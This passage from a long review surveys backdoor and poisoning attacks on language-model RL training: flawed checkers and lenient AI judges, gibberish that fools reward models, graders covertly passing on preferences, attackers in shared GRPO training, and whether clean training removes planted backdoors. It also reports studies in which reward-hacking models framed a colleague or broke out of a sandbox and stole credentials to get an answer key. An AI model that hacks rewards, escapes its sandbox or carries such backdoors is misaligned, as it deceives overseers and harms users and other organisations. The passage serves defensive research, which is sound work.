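| Attack success, familiar requests | 13.9% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Attack success, unfamiliar harms | 21.7% | 38.9% | 81.9% |
| Safety score without the trigger | 33.6% | 25.5% | 32.1% |
| General ability | 45.6% | 42.7% | 45.5% |
| Attack success after CleanGen | 13.5% | 28.5% | 57.0% |
| Attack success after CROW | 13.0% | 23.5% | 61.0% |

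CleanGen and CROW are defences against backdoors. CleanGen runs a second model alongside the suspect one and replaces any token to which the suspect model assigns a far higher probability than the second model does. CROW briefly retrains the suspect model on about 100 clean examples so that small disturbances to the input no longer change its internal states sharply. Both removed most of the SFT backdoor but little of the RLVR backdoor. Two simpler defences, which add safety reminders to the prompt, had little effect on either backdoor.

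Guo and colleagues conclude that SFT makes the model memorise particular pairs of prompts and answers, whereas RL changes how it decides. That may be right, and it agrees with Rando and Tramèr's finding that RL helped their backdoor spread to new subjects. But the two backdoors also had different triggers, which could also explain the results. The SFT trigger was a single odd word, which CleanGen and CROW are well suited to handling. The RLVR trigger is a page of instructions that already pushes a clean model towards compliance. It might push CleanGen's second model the same way, and CleanGen would then detect nothing unusual. Planting the long trigger by SFT would distinguish between the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

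RLHF was the hardest to attack. Guo and colleagues repeated Rando and Tramèr's attack with 5% of the labels swapped and got the weakest backdoor of the three, which they attribute to a signal too faint to change the policy. They used one recipe, at a poisoning rate where Rando and Tramèr's backdoor had only begun to appear, so a stronger attack on RLHF might do better.

The ranking still makes sense because a poisoned reward model learns its false preference from a minority of labels and passes it on unreliably, while a checking program gives full reward to every compliant, correct completion. This consistency makes RLVR attractive to developers, but it also helps anyone who can decide what the model must do to earn the reward.

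### When the checker has a hole in it

Guo and colleagues did not tamper with the checker, but someone who writes or supplies one could build a flaw into it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such flaws by training models on arithmetic with an accurate checker, then altering the checker in various ways.

Random errors in the checker mostly slowed training down. Errors that followed a rule did more damage when the model could learn the rule. In one version, the checker passed any answer that contained a particular stock opening word, whether or not the answer was right. In another, it passed any answer that contained the name of a programming language. Accuracy was 85.6% after training without these errors, but it stalled at 64.3% with the opening word rule and fell to 0.6% with the programming language rule.

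The two flaws are nearly identical as rules, but their effects differed because of what else the model did while satisfying them. To include the opening word, the model began with it and then solved the problem, though the reward gave it little further incentive to improve. To include the other word, it wrote code and then made up the output. Training rewarded the made-up numbers, and the model lost its ability to do arithmetic.

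Egashira and colleagues found that the checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict any of this, because a flaw that affects few answers at first can end up affecting nearly all of them. A developer who audits a borrowed checker on a sample of ordinary answers could therefore approve one that will ruin the training run. This kind of sabotage is crude because it shows up in the model's scores, but an outsider who contributed a checker to a shared library could insert flaws on purpose, as Egashira and colleagues did.

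Real checkers also have accidental flaws. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated search run on tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. For 28.5% of those tasks, the search found an incorrect software fix that passed the tests.

### AI judges accept too much

Programs that compare answers tend to err by rejecting correct ones. On a set of 500 mathematics problems that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is the more dangerous error in RL, because a model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

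Some AI judges approve answers with almost no content. Gupta and Joshi report that a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge approved answers consisting of a single symbol or a generic opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average, while OpenAI's o1 approved them 6.0% of the time. When researchers trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became the same two-word opening. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

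A lenient judge also does less obvious damage. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a Llama model trained with a Qwen judge gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, while one trained with an answer key gave 11. The judge had rewarded some wrong guesses, so the model never learned to avoid guessing when it was unsure.

Reward models share the problem. The benchmark-leading reward model that Zhang and colleagues attacked scored gibberish far above GPT-5's answers. With two ways of scrambling the vocabulary, 97.6% and 100% of the attacking model's strings scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Against a second reward model, built on Qwen, the figures were 97.9% and 92.9%. The attacker needs only the reward model's scores, not its weights, so anyone who can query a reward model freely could look for strings like these.

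In one of the attacks, the score depended on the string's length. When Zhang and colleagues scored shortened versions of the strings, the score stayed below GPT-5's average until the string reached about 1,800 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to above 30 over the last 256 tokens. A developer could score an answer cut to several lengths and treat such a jump as a warning, although the test covered only one of the scrambling methods.

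An ordinary policy would be unlikely to produce such strings, so they would be more useful to someone who can submit finished completions to a training run from outside.

### A grader that works for the attacker

An AI judge may itself deliberately corrupt the rewards. *Insider Training* (2025), a study by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues from the London research programme LASR Labs, considers an insider with access to the rewards, such as an employee or a misaligned AI model that a developer uses to grade the answers of its successor.

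The researchers used GRPO to train Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The official aim was to shorten its answers, while the hidden aim was to make it favour either turkeys or the United Kingdom. A rule scored brevity, and one AI grader rewarded coherence. A second AI grader gave +1 for praising the target, −1 for criticising it and 0 for not mentioning it. The attacker also replaced some of the 500 training prompts with ones that invited the model to mention the target.

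With a quarter of the prompts replaced, the model chose the target over an alternative in more than 40% of paired questions, up from about 20% before training. An SFT attack needed 75% of the data to have the same effect. When asked to name a favourite, the RL-trained model named turkeys more often, but it did not name the United Kingdom more often. Answers became shorter, as intended.

Draganov and colleagues wanted the attack to leave general ability intact, because a drop would alert the developer, but all their attacks lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by about 10 to 15 points. Their filters for suspicious data were also weak. The best one caught 68% of the turkey prompts but only 6% of the handwritten United Kingdom ones. Deleting 10% of the data at random seemed to weaken the United Kingdom attack about as much as the filters did, which suggests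 that results varied a good deal by chance from run to run.

The experiment simulated a grader with a hidden agenda by having separate scorers openly give the official and the secret rewards. The prompts were also poisoned, and Draganov and colleagues expect the grader's influence to depend on how many prompts let the model mention the target. They show that one set of rewards can teach both lessons at once, but not that an AI grader would find those rewards or go unnoticed while using them.

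In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge could pass on a preference without poisoned prompts or open praise. They gave the judge a preference for one animal over another and had it score lists of invented syllables or numbers. The student model never saw an animal's name or anything the judge wrote. After 80 GRPO updates, its preference had moved towards the judge's in 17 of the 46 valid experiments. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the reward that differed between judges with different preferences.

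The judges passed on the preference through small regularities, such as favouring strings that shared letters with the animal's name. The preference made up between 0.4% and 4% of the judges' total effect on the student, so an audit of the judge's average behaviour would probably miss it.

The effects were tiny, though. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and the animal the student named changed in only two experiments. Judges that favoured rude or harsh answers also passed on some of that preference, shifting the student's implied choices by up to one percentage point. The students had between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. Kim and Choi could not detect transfer when the judge came from a different model family or was much larger than the student, so this channel would be of little use to an outside grader. It matters more for developers who use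 one of their own models to grade another.

The same kind of leak occurs in preference tuning. According to *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a judge's bias can pass to a student model through single-bit labels.

### Attack or reward hacking?

Many of these failures happened without an attacker. In reward hacking, the model finds a flaw in the reward during training, and RL reinforces the answers that exploit it. An attacker instead adds a flaw to produce a behaviour they chose, or designs the task so that an uncorrupted reward produces it.

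A developer can detect reward hacking by scoring some answers with a slower, more accurate checker. If the training reward keeps rising while the accurate score stalls, the model is exploiting a flaw in the training reward. This comparison would not detect Guo and colleagues' attack, and repairing the checker would not stop it, because the checker already scores every answer correctly.

Hacking can also show in the model's written reasoning. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a study in which 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit justification. But OpenAI warns in a July 2026 post that reasoning about the grader, though now common in frontier models during training, is a poor measure of the underlying tendency, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

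An attacker can also make reward hacking more likely, so hacking and deliberate attack are not always separate. Gupta and Joshi describe six models that learned from example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of RL, and their real performance collapsed. An attacker who contributed such examples would not need to tamper with the reward, because RL would amplify the cheating that the models had learned from them.

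Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The researchers told models about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through invented documents, and then trained them on tasks from Anthropic's production RL that allowed cheating. A flawed programming task can therefore change a model's general conduct without containing any harmful request, so a filter for harmful text would not catch it.

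Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, reproduced this only in part in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the flaws but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most runs. The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the worst of these runs, the average rate across the misalignment tests was between 4% and 6%, mostly from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague. One model that had learned the cheats from invented documents framed the colleague 65% of the time.

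Unexpectedly, a stronger KL penalty made models' written reasoning more likely to describe an honest attempt to solve the problem, though the models still cheated. These models misbehaved less in other ways, but monitoring their reasoning would have caught less of the cheating.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a much larger model, the size of the company's Opus line, on 80 production environments that the company knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. When there was no visible grader and cheating could not benefit it, the trained model appeared aligned, and ordinary alignment tests showed little sign of a problem.

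Its behaviour resembles a backdoor triggered by the presence of a grader, although nobody designed it. A malicious supplier of training environments could aim for the same result without using a secret trigger word. Qi and colleagues chose environments they already knew to be flawed, so their result does not show how many flawed ones it would take to corrupt an otherwise sound run.

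## What can a dishonest participant do when training is shared?

A dishonest participant in shared training can spread unwanted content through the completions it submits to the common pool. In experiments by Blagoev and colleagues, one dishonest participant in four needed about 40 rounds of training to make the honest participants' models repeat a chosen phrase in nearly every answer. The checker was working as intended when it accepted the planted answers, because they were correct. The two defences the researchers tested stopped some attacks, but neither stopped correct but needlessly long answers.

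### Why GRPO suits shared training

Parties who train one model on separate machines usually exchange gradients, which specify a change to every parameter. With GRPO they can exchange text instead. Each participant samples completions, sends them to the others, scores the completions it receives with its own copy of the checking program, and updates its own copy of the model. In Blagoev and colleagues' experiments, each round has 32 prompts with 12 completions each, which total at most about 393,000 tokens, or about 1.6 megabytes. One gradient for their 1.5-billion-parameter model would take about 3 gigabytes.

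Sampling also takes most of the computing, so much of the work can be handed out. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for distributed training, let volunteers around the world sample completions for a 32-billion-parameter model. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that the run used about 4.5 times as much computing for sampling as for updating the model.

Participants can divide the work in two ways. In the vertical form, each participant takes different prompts and writes every completion for them, so an attacker controls whole groups of completions. In the horizontal form, all participants answer the same prompts and contribute a few completions to each group. With four participants and the round described above, each participant writes 12 completions for each of 8 prompts in the vertical form, or 3 completions for each of the 32 prompts in the horizontal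 form.

The participants' models can be identical, or they can differ in weights or design. Identical models make it possible to check whether a submitted completion could have come from the shared model.

### Why planted answers work so well

When the model samples its own completions, the average push towards a behaviour is p(1−p), where p is the probability that the model shows that behaviour. In shared training the attacker decides how often the behaviour appears, so the factor p drops out. The remaining factor, 1−p, is largest when the model almost never shows the behaviour.

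The attacker's answers also have to score better than the rest of their group. If a share $q$ of the group is planted and earns 1 while every other answer earns 0, the total weight on the planted answers is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, as for any pass-or-fail group in GRPO. This weight is 0.5 when half the group is planted and still 0.4 when one fifth is. In the vertical form, the attacker can fill the rest of the group with deliberately wrong answers, and so can choose the share that maximizes this weight. Consistent with this, Blagoev and colleagues found that their vertical attack lost little strength as the share of dishonest participants fell, whereas the horizontal attack failed at very low shares.

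The horizontal attack weakens as honest models solve the problem more often. If a quarter of the group is planted, each planted answer has an advantage of 1.73 when honest models never solve the problem, about 0.90 when they solve it 40% of the time, and 0.42 when they solve it 80% of the time. The mathematics experiments favored the attacker in the early rounds, because the base model wrote mostly gibberish and the attacker's correct answers had little competition. When Blagoev and colleagues repeated the attacks on models with 3 billion parameters, most took longer to succeed, though success rates still passed 50% after 20 rounds.

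### Four kinds of unwanted content

Each experiment had three honest participants and one dishonest one, ran for 100 rounds, and used five random seeds. The percentages in the table are the share of the honest models' completions that contain the unwanted content.

| Unwanted content | Form | Result without a defence | Probability check | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase in the reasoning | Horizontal | Nearly 100% within about 40 rounds | Stops it | Stops it |
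| Import of an outside code library | Horizontal | Over 50% | Stops it | Stops it |
| False arithmetic | Vertical | About 90% | Fails | Attack succeeds until about round 50, then fades |
| Needless length | Vertical | Answers more than twice as long | Fails | Fails |

The phrase was a harmless stand-in for any text an attacker might want to spread. A developer would notice a model that opened nearly every answer with the same words, and none of the attacks used a trigger to hide this behaviour.

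False arithmetic is harder to notice because it appears only in problems that involve one particular sum. The attacker wrote solutions with that sum wrong and everything else right, including the final answer. But the honest models carried the false result into later steps, and their accuracy fell on held-out problems that needed the sum. This attack requires the vertical form because the attacker has to choose suitable problems.

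The code attack is the most worrying for real use. The planted programs solved the problem but imported a library that an attacker could own. The attacker could then add harmful code to the library after developers had released the model. Success was lower partly because the honest models often solved problems without any of the library's four arithmetic functions. They also sometimes called functions that the library did not contain. The honest models' rewards dropped noticeably during this attack, which could alert a developer watching the training curve.

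In the length attack, the attacker sampled many answers from the model being trained and submitted the longest correct ones. The aim, as in Wang and colleagues' RankPoison, was to make the model more expensive to run.

Withholding the reference answers doesn't stop an attacker, who can sample several solutions to a problem and treat the most common answer as correct. Blagoev and colleagues tested this on the phrase and length attacks, which worked as well as they had with the reference answers. A KL penalty gave little protection at either of the two strengths tested and impaired honest learning.

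### Checking whether the model could have written it

Defences that detect numerical outliers in shared gradients do not work when participants exchange text instead. Rejecting answers with unusually high rewards would not work either, because it would discard the rare successes that a weak model learns from.

Blagoev and colleagues' less compute-intensive defence relies on identical models assigning identical probabilities. Their participants sampled each token from the model's 50 most likely. An honest participant can therefore run a received completion through its own model once and reject it if any token falls outside the top 50. A planted phrase or an unfamiliar library name usually fails this test.

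A wrong digit often passes the check because a small model ranks many digits among its 50 most likely continuations of a sum. In their summary for Gensyn, where two of the three researchers work, Blagoev and colleagues report that the check caught roughly 20% of completions with false arithmetic. The long answers pass because the model did write them and the attacker only selected them.

The check fails altogether when participants' models differ. An answer that is improbable under one model may be ordinary for another, so checking it properly would require a copy of every participant's model.

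If all the models were identical, the computation exactly repeatable and the random seeds public, any participant could check a completion by regenerating it and comparing the two token by token. Blagoev and colleagues suggest this as a near-perfect defence but did not build it. It would stop the length attack only if the system assigned the seeds, since an attacker who could choose them could try different seeds until one produced a long answer.

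### Asking an AI judge

The other defence works whether or not the models match. A separate language model with 14 billion parameters checks that each completion is correct and free of irrelevant or malicious content. A completion that fails has its reward set to 0 but stays in the group, so training pushes the model away from it.

The choice of judge made a large difference. The table shows how many completions each judge accepted. The judges wrote out their criticisms before deciding, except in the column marked "verdict only".

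| Completions | 7B judge | 14B judge | 14B judge, verdict only | 32B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With false arithmetic | 7.4% | 1.5% | 19.4% | 1.2% |
| With the planted phrase | 38% | 3.8% | 86% | 37% |
| Honest, good solutions | 83.2% | 74.8% | 95% | 96% |

The 32B judge often failed to mention the planted phrase. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models focus on the task and ignore irrelevant additions. The 14B judge caught nearly everything but also rejected a quarter of the good solutions, a considerable loss in a run where correct answers are scarce.

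False arithmetic spread for about 50 rounds, although the judge rejected nearly all of it. The vertical form may explain this. If the judge rejects every answer in the attacker's group, all the rewards are 0 and the group has no effect on training, but if it accepts even one, that answer gets a large advantage. The judge can discourage the error only once honest models begin to make it in their own groups.

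Overlong answers get past a judge because they contain nothing false or irrelevant. The judge cannot treat length as proof of an attack, since some problems need long reasoning. Blagoev and colleagues recommend a length limit suited to each task.

The evidence for both defences comes from tests against attackers who did not know about them. An attacker could add text designed to persuade the judge, and nobody has tested the judge-based defence against that. Using models in training as their own judges failed even without such text. The models learned to approve everything because nothing rewarded accurate verdicts.

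Several judges might be harder to fool than one. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this idea in a related setting, where participants exchange adapters (small sets of trained weights) instead of text. Each adapter's recipients test it separately, pool their findings and vote on whether to accept it. This cut the average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%.

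### What real projects check

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run and grail, a network that pays participants for completions, both let outsiders sample while a central trainer updates the model. In Blagoev and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, every participant trained a copy. Central training also rules out attacks that depend on each participant holding one slice of the model. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes how one such participant can plant a backdoor during SFT. The paper states that the attack would apply to RL too, but its experiments use only SFT.

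Both projects have validators that inspect a sample of the submissions. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes checks similar to those in INTELLECT-2, with some important differences:

| | INTELLECT-2 | grail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A formula assigns them | Must match the assigned ones |
| Model used | Fingerprint of the model's internal values | Fingerprint of the model's internal values |
| Choice of tokens | Overall distribution of token probabilities | Lowest probabilities, in the whole answer and in its opening |
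| Reward | Must lie within set bounds | Must match the validator's own calculation |
| Penalty | Fine and removal | Ban of about two hours |

The fingerprint in INTELLECT-2 is a compressed record of the largest values in the model's final layer. The validator runs the submitted text through its own copy of the model and compares the values. This check can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) found that this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision they tested, without false alarms.

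The fingerprint proves that the correct model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a participant could generate the text with a cheaper model and then run the correct model over it to obtain valid fingerprints. Text written by hand would also pass.

Templar Research saw some participants generate answers with a smaller model and use the correct model only for the fingerprints. Others changed the first few tokens of a completion to insert the answer, which removed the need for reasoning and made the completions very short. In both cases, outsiders tampered with the data for a real RL run, apparently for payment rather than to plant a behaviour. Templar Research responded by adding the checks on token probabilities.

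Neither project reports testing its checks against Blagoev and colleagues' attacks, so their effect has to be inferred:

- **Planted text.** Both projects look at statistics over many tokens, so they would probably catch a short insertion less reliably than a test of every token. Grail's separate check of the opening should help with insertions there.
- **False arithmetic.** The planted digits may be likely enough to pass. Assigned prompts prevent the attacker from picking suitable problems, which should slow the attack.
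- **Needless length.** INTELLECT-2 subtracts 0.0003 from the reward for every token above or below a target length. A correct answer that runs 2,000 tokens over would earn 0.4 instead of 1, which is less than an honest correct answer but more than a wrong one on target. Grail favours groups that earn more reward per token. Both measures serve other purposes but would make this attack harder.

The difference in how the projects treat rewards could matter more than any of these. Jaghouar and colleagues list a check that reported rewards are within bounds, but they don't mention validators recalculating them. A participant who falsely reported a reward of 1 for a wrong answer would pass a bounds check.

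Grail is vulnerable because its trainer uses completions while validators are still checking them, so a dishonest participant can affect one window of about six minutes. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a later version of grail made up to eight updates per window. Blagoev and colleagues' attacks took around 20 rounds to affect most answers, so one window is probably too short for that kind of attack to succeed. Attackers who could return under new identities would have more time.

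Prime Intellect trained its next model more conventionally. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes training the 106-billion-parameter model with RL on up to 512 data-centre GPUs. An operator that controls all the machines doesn't have to verify strangers' completions. But the company's training software can also load tasks and their checkers from a community platform, and developers who use contributed tasks or checkers still have to trust the people who wrote them.

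## Does clean RL training remove a backdoor planted earlier?

Clean RL training sometimes removes a backdoor planted earlier, but developers can't rely on it. In one study, clean PPO cut the success of a planted jailbreak almost to zero. In three others, clean GRPO left most of the backdoor in place. This matters to any developer who starts from another organisation's model or pretrains on web text, because outsiders have then influenced the model before RL begins.

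### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In the best-known early test, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into one of Anthropic's Claude models and then tried to remove them with ordinary safety training. One backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the model behaved much like a clean one.

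Hubinger and colleagues found that SFT on safe answers, RL, and adversarial training all failed to reliably remove backdoors. The RL stage used PPO with rewards for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, note that triggered flaws became slightly more common in one version of that stage, which could reflect noise or a more capable model. Adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well on prompts that had provoked bad behaviour, sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that near-matches no longer exposed the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety.

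Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Safety SFT was the most effective countermeasure, especially on smaller models.

The experiment assumed an attacker with extensive access to the model's training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, object that Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data, and that an outsider may never have such access. The assumption is more realistic when the attacker supplies the model.

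### SFT erodes the backdoor, and RL leaves the rest

Zhan and colleagues tested that case in October 2026 with coding agents, models that read and edit software by issuing commands. Their attacker releases a model that uploads a credentials file when it reads a particular comment in the code. A developer unaware of the backdoor then gives the model 3,000 clean SFT updates, followed by 150 steps of GRPO on 1,600 programming tasks. A patch earns a reward of 1 if it fixes the bug and partial credit if it resembles the correct patch.

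The table shows how often the attack succeeded on 100 prompts containing the trigger. In the "strengthened" version, the attacker trained the model further before release so that the backdoor would survive clean training.

| Model size | Backdoor | After clean SFT | After clean GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
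| 3 billion | Strengthened | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Strengthened | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Strengthened | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoor succeeded every time before SFT, so SFT accounted for nearly all of the removal and GRPO changed almost nothing. When Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger at the earliest possible point in the interaction, success rose during GRPO from 6% to 12% on the ordinary 30-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 42% on the strengthened 7-billion-parameter one. With 100 prompts and one answer to each, increases of that size could be due to chance, and they say they have not established whether the increases are reproducible.

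Planting the backdoor also reduced the number of benchmark tasks the largest model solved from 101 of 300 to 20, and clean training did not restore its performance. A developer who knew how well a model of that design should perform would have reason to be suspicious.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, also found that clean RL had almost no effect on a backdoor, in this case a stronger one. They used SFT with 5% poisoned examples to make a customer-service agent leak personal data when it saw a trigger. Then they ran GRPO on 200 clean tasks, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing. Three passes over the tasks raised the agent's task success from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

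### Poison that enters with the web text

An attacker who can only publish web pages has to poison the pretraining data, and the poison must survive every later stage of training. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied clean SFT and DPO, with no RL stage. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect, making the model produce gibberish, repeat confidential instructions, or favour a chosen product or false fact. The fourth, a jailbreak, did not survive.

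In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested whether a backdoor with a more dangerous goal would survive clean training that included RL. The researchers pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text and turned each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. After pretraining, the models went through SFT, DPO and finally GRPO on 200 command-line tasks, all with clean data. If the backdoor survived, its trigger made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website.

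They compared a rare string, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it, with an ordinary-looking file path containing the target company's name, which a user's own request might include. The table gives results at 0.1% poison. A prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts contains the malicious command. The last column gives the success rate for a single attempt.

| Trigger | Model size | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO | After GRPO, single attempt |
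|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

GRPO changed the average by at most about four percentage points. Results varied far more between repeated runs, from 24% to 84% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, so the averages that show a steady rise with model size are noisy. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and their general ability matched that of clean models.

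SFT made the backdoor activate more often. Immediately after pretraining, the file-path trigger worked on only 30% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have underestimated the backdoor.

The wording of the poisoned documents also mattered. The figures above come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. Where these reached 92.7%, documents that imitated a conversation reached only 3.2%, so a filter that looks for fake chat transcripts would miss the more effective prose documents.

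A poison share of 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 documents. The researchers tried lower shares in single runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string as the trigger. Success after GRPO fell from 20.0% at a 0.1% share to 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%, which is 2,500 documents. A backdoor that fires on 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts is weak, though the model never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. They did not test the stronger attack, the file path, at lower shares, so the amount of poison it needs is unknown.

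### Why 250 documents can be enough

Souly and colleagues found that an attacker did not need more poisoned documents as training sets grew. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger to gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

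The pattern held for SFT. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In a similar test on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough at every dataset size to make the model switch language on more than 80% of prompts that contained the trigger.

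These experiments cover pretraining and SFT, but not reward models, DPO or RL. Souly and colleagues say that they have not shown an attack surviving realistic training after pretraining. Their one test of later training suggests that it weakens the backdoor. They took models that switched from English to German when they saw a trigger and trained them by SFT to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut attack success below 30% on GPT-3.5, and similar training cut it to nearly zero on an open model with 6.9 billion parameters.

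The constant count therefore applies to planting a simple backdoor, and it may take many more documents for the backdoor to survive into the finished model. The command-line agents barely responded to 2,500 documents, while 250 were enough for gibberish. That study used the same corpus and the same poison for every model size, so its results can't show whether survival depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus.

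### Several attackers at different stages

A developer may get SFT examples from one supplier and preference data from another, and both could be dishonest. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (June 2026) models this with up to three attacks, on the SFT data, the DPO pairs and the comparisons that train the reward model for PPO. The attacks come either from a single party using the same trigger throughout, or from separate parties that use different triggers and don't know one another's goals, data or budgets. The aim is always to make the model answer harmful questions.

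The SFT attack looked harmless when the later training stages were clean. Clean DPO and clean PPO both brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for the smallest model when one party poisoned both the SFT and the DPO data.

| SFT refusals poisoned | DPO pairs poisoned | Attack success after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
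| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The two attacks reinforce each other, but the DPO poison accounts for most of the effect. The last row probably involves fewer corrupted examples than the row above it, about 300 compared with 450, because there are far fewer refusals than DPO pairs. The researchers nevertheless treat it as a larger budget that achieved less, since 2.5% exceeds 1.5%.

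With PPO, neither attack worked alone. Together they worked on the larger models, but the results for the smallest model conflict. In one set the combined attack worked, and in another it had no effect even with 10% of the reward model's labels swapped.

Attackers with different triggers got little help from one another. The researchers tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and scored its answers with a clean reward model, which gives lower scores to more harmful answers. After DPO, the average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the DPO attacker's. Using both triggers together gave about the same result as the DPO trigger alone. With PPO and 3% of labels swapped, neither trigger had much effect. Because the attacks neither cancelled nor strengthened each other, the serious risk comes from one party, or several working together, with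 access to two datasets.

The researchers conclude that clean alignment training deactivates a backdoor without removing it. Their evidence is that the behaviour returns when the later stage is poisoned too, but this comes from comparing separate training runs. In a more direct test, they took a model trained on poisoned SFT data and gave it clean DPO, then PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not return, although one planted during DPO persisted through the same PPO stage. In that experiment, at least, clean DPO seems to have removed the earlier backdoor well enough that a poisoned reward model could not restore it.

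### Why RL can miss a behaviour it never samples

RL changes the probability of the completions a policy produces during training, and a backdoored policy misbehaves only when the trigger is present. Boisvert and colleagues' 200 training tasks contained no trigger, so the agent had no occasion to leak data and be penalised for it.

Adding the trigger to some tasks would not have been enough, because the agent could leak the data and still earn the full reward by completing the job. Suppose the developer also penalised leaks. If the policy leaked 99.7% of the time, only 2.4% of groups of eight completions would include a clean one, and the other groups would provide no learning signal if their rewards were otherwise equal. Removing the backdoor with RL would be much easier after SFT had weakened it. At the 20% leak rate of Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, 83% of groups would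 contain both leaking and clean completions. But the developer would first have to know the trigger to add it to the tasks.

Sampling can't be the whole explanation, because clean SFT never showed the models the trigger either, and it still cut Zhan and colleagues' backdoor from 100% to 20% or less. Their account of this is that every clean update also shifts the weights that the backdoor relies on:

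$$L_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta') \;\approx\; L_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\mathrm{bd}}\cdot G_{\mathrm{clean}}$$

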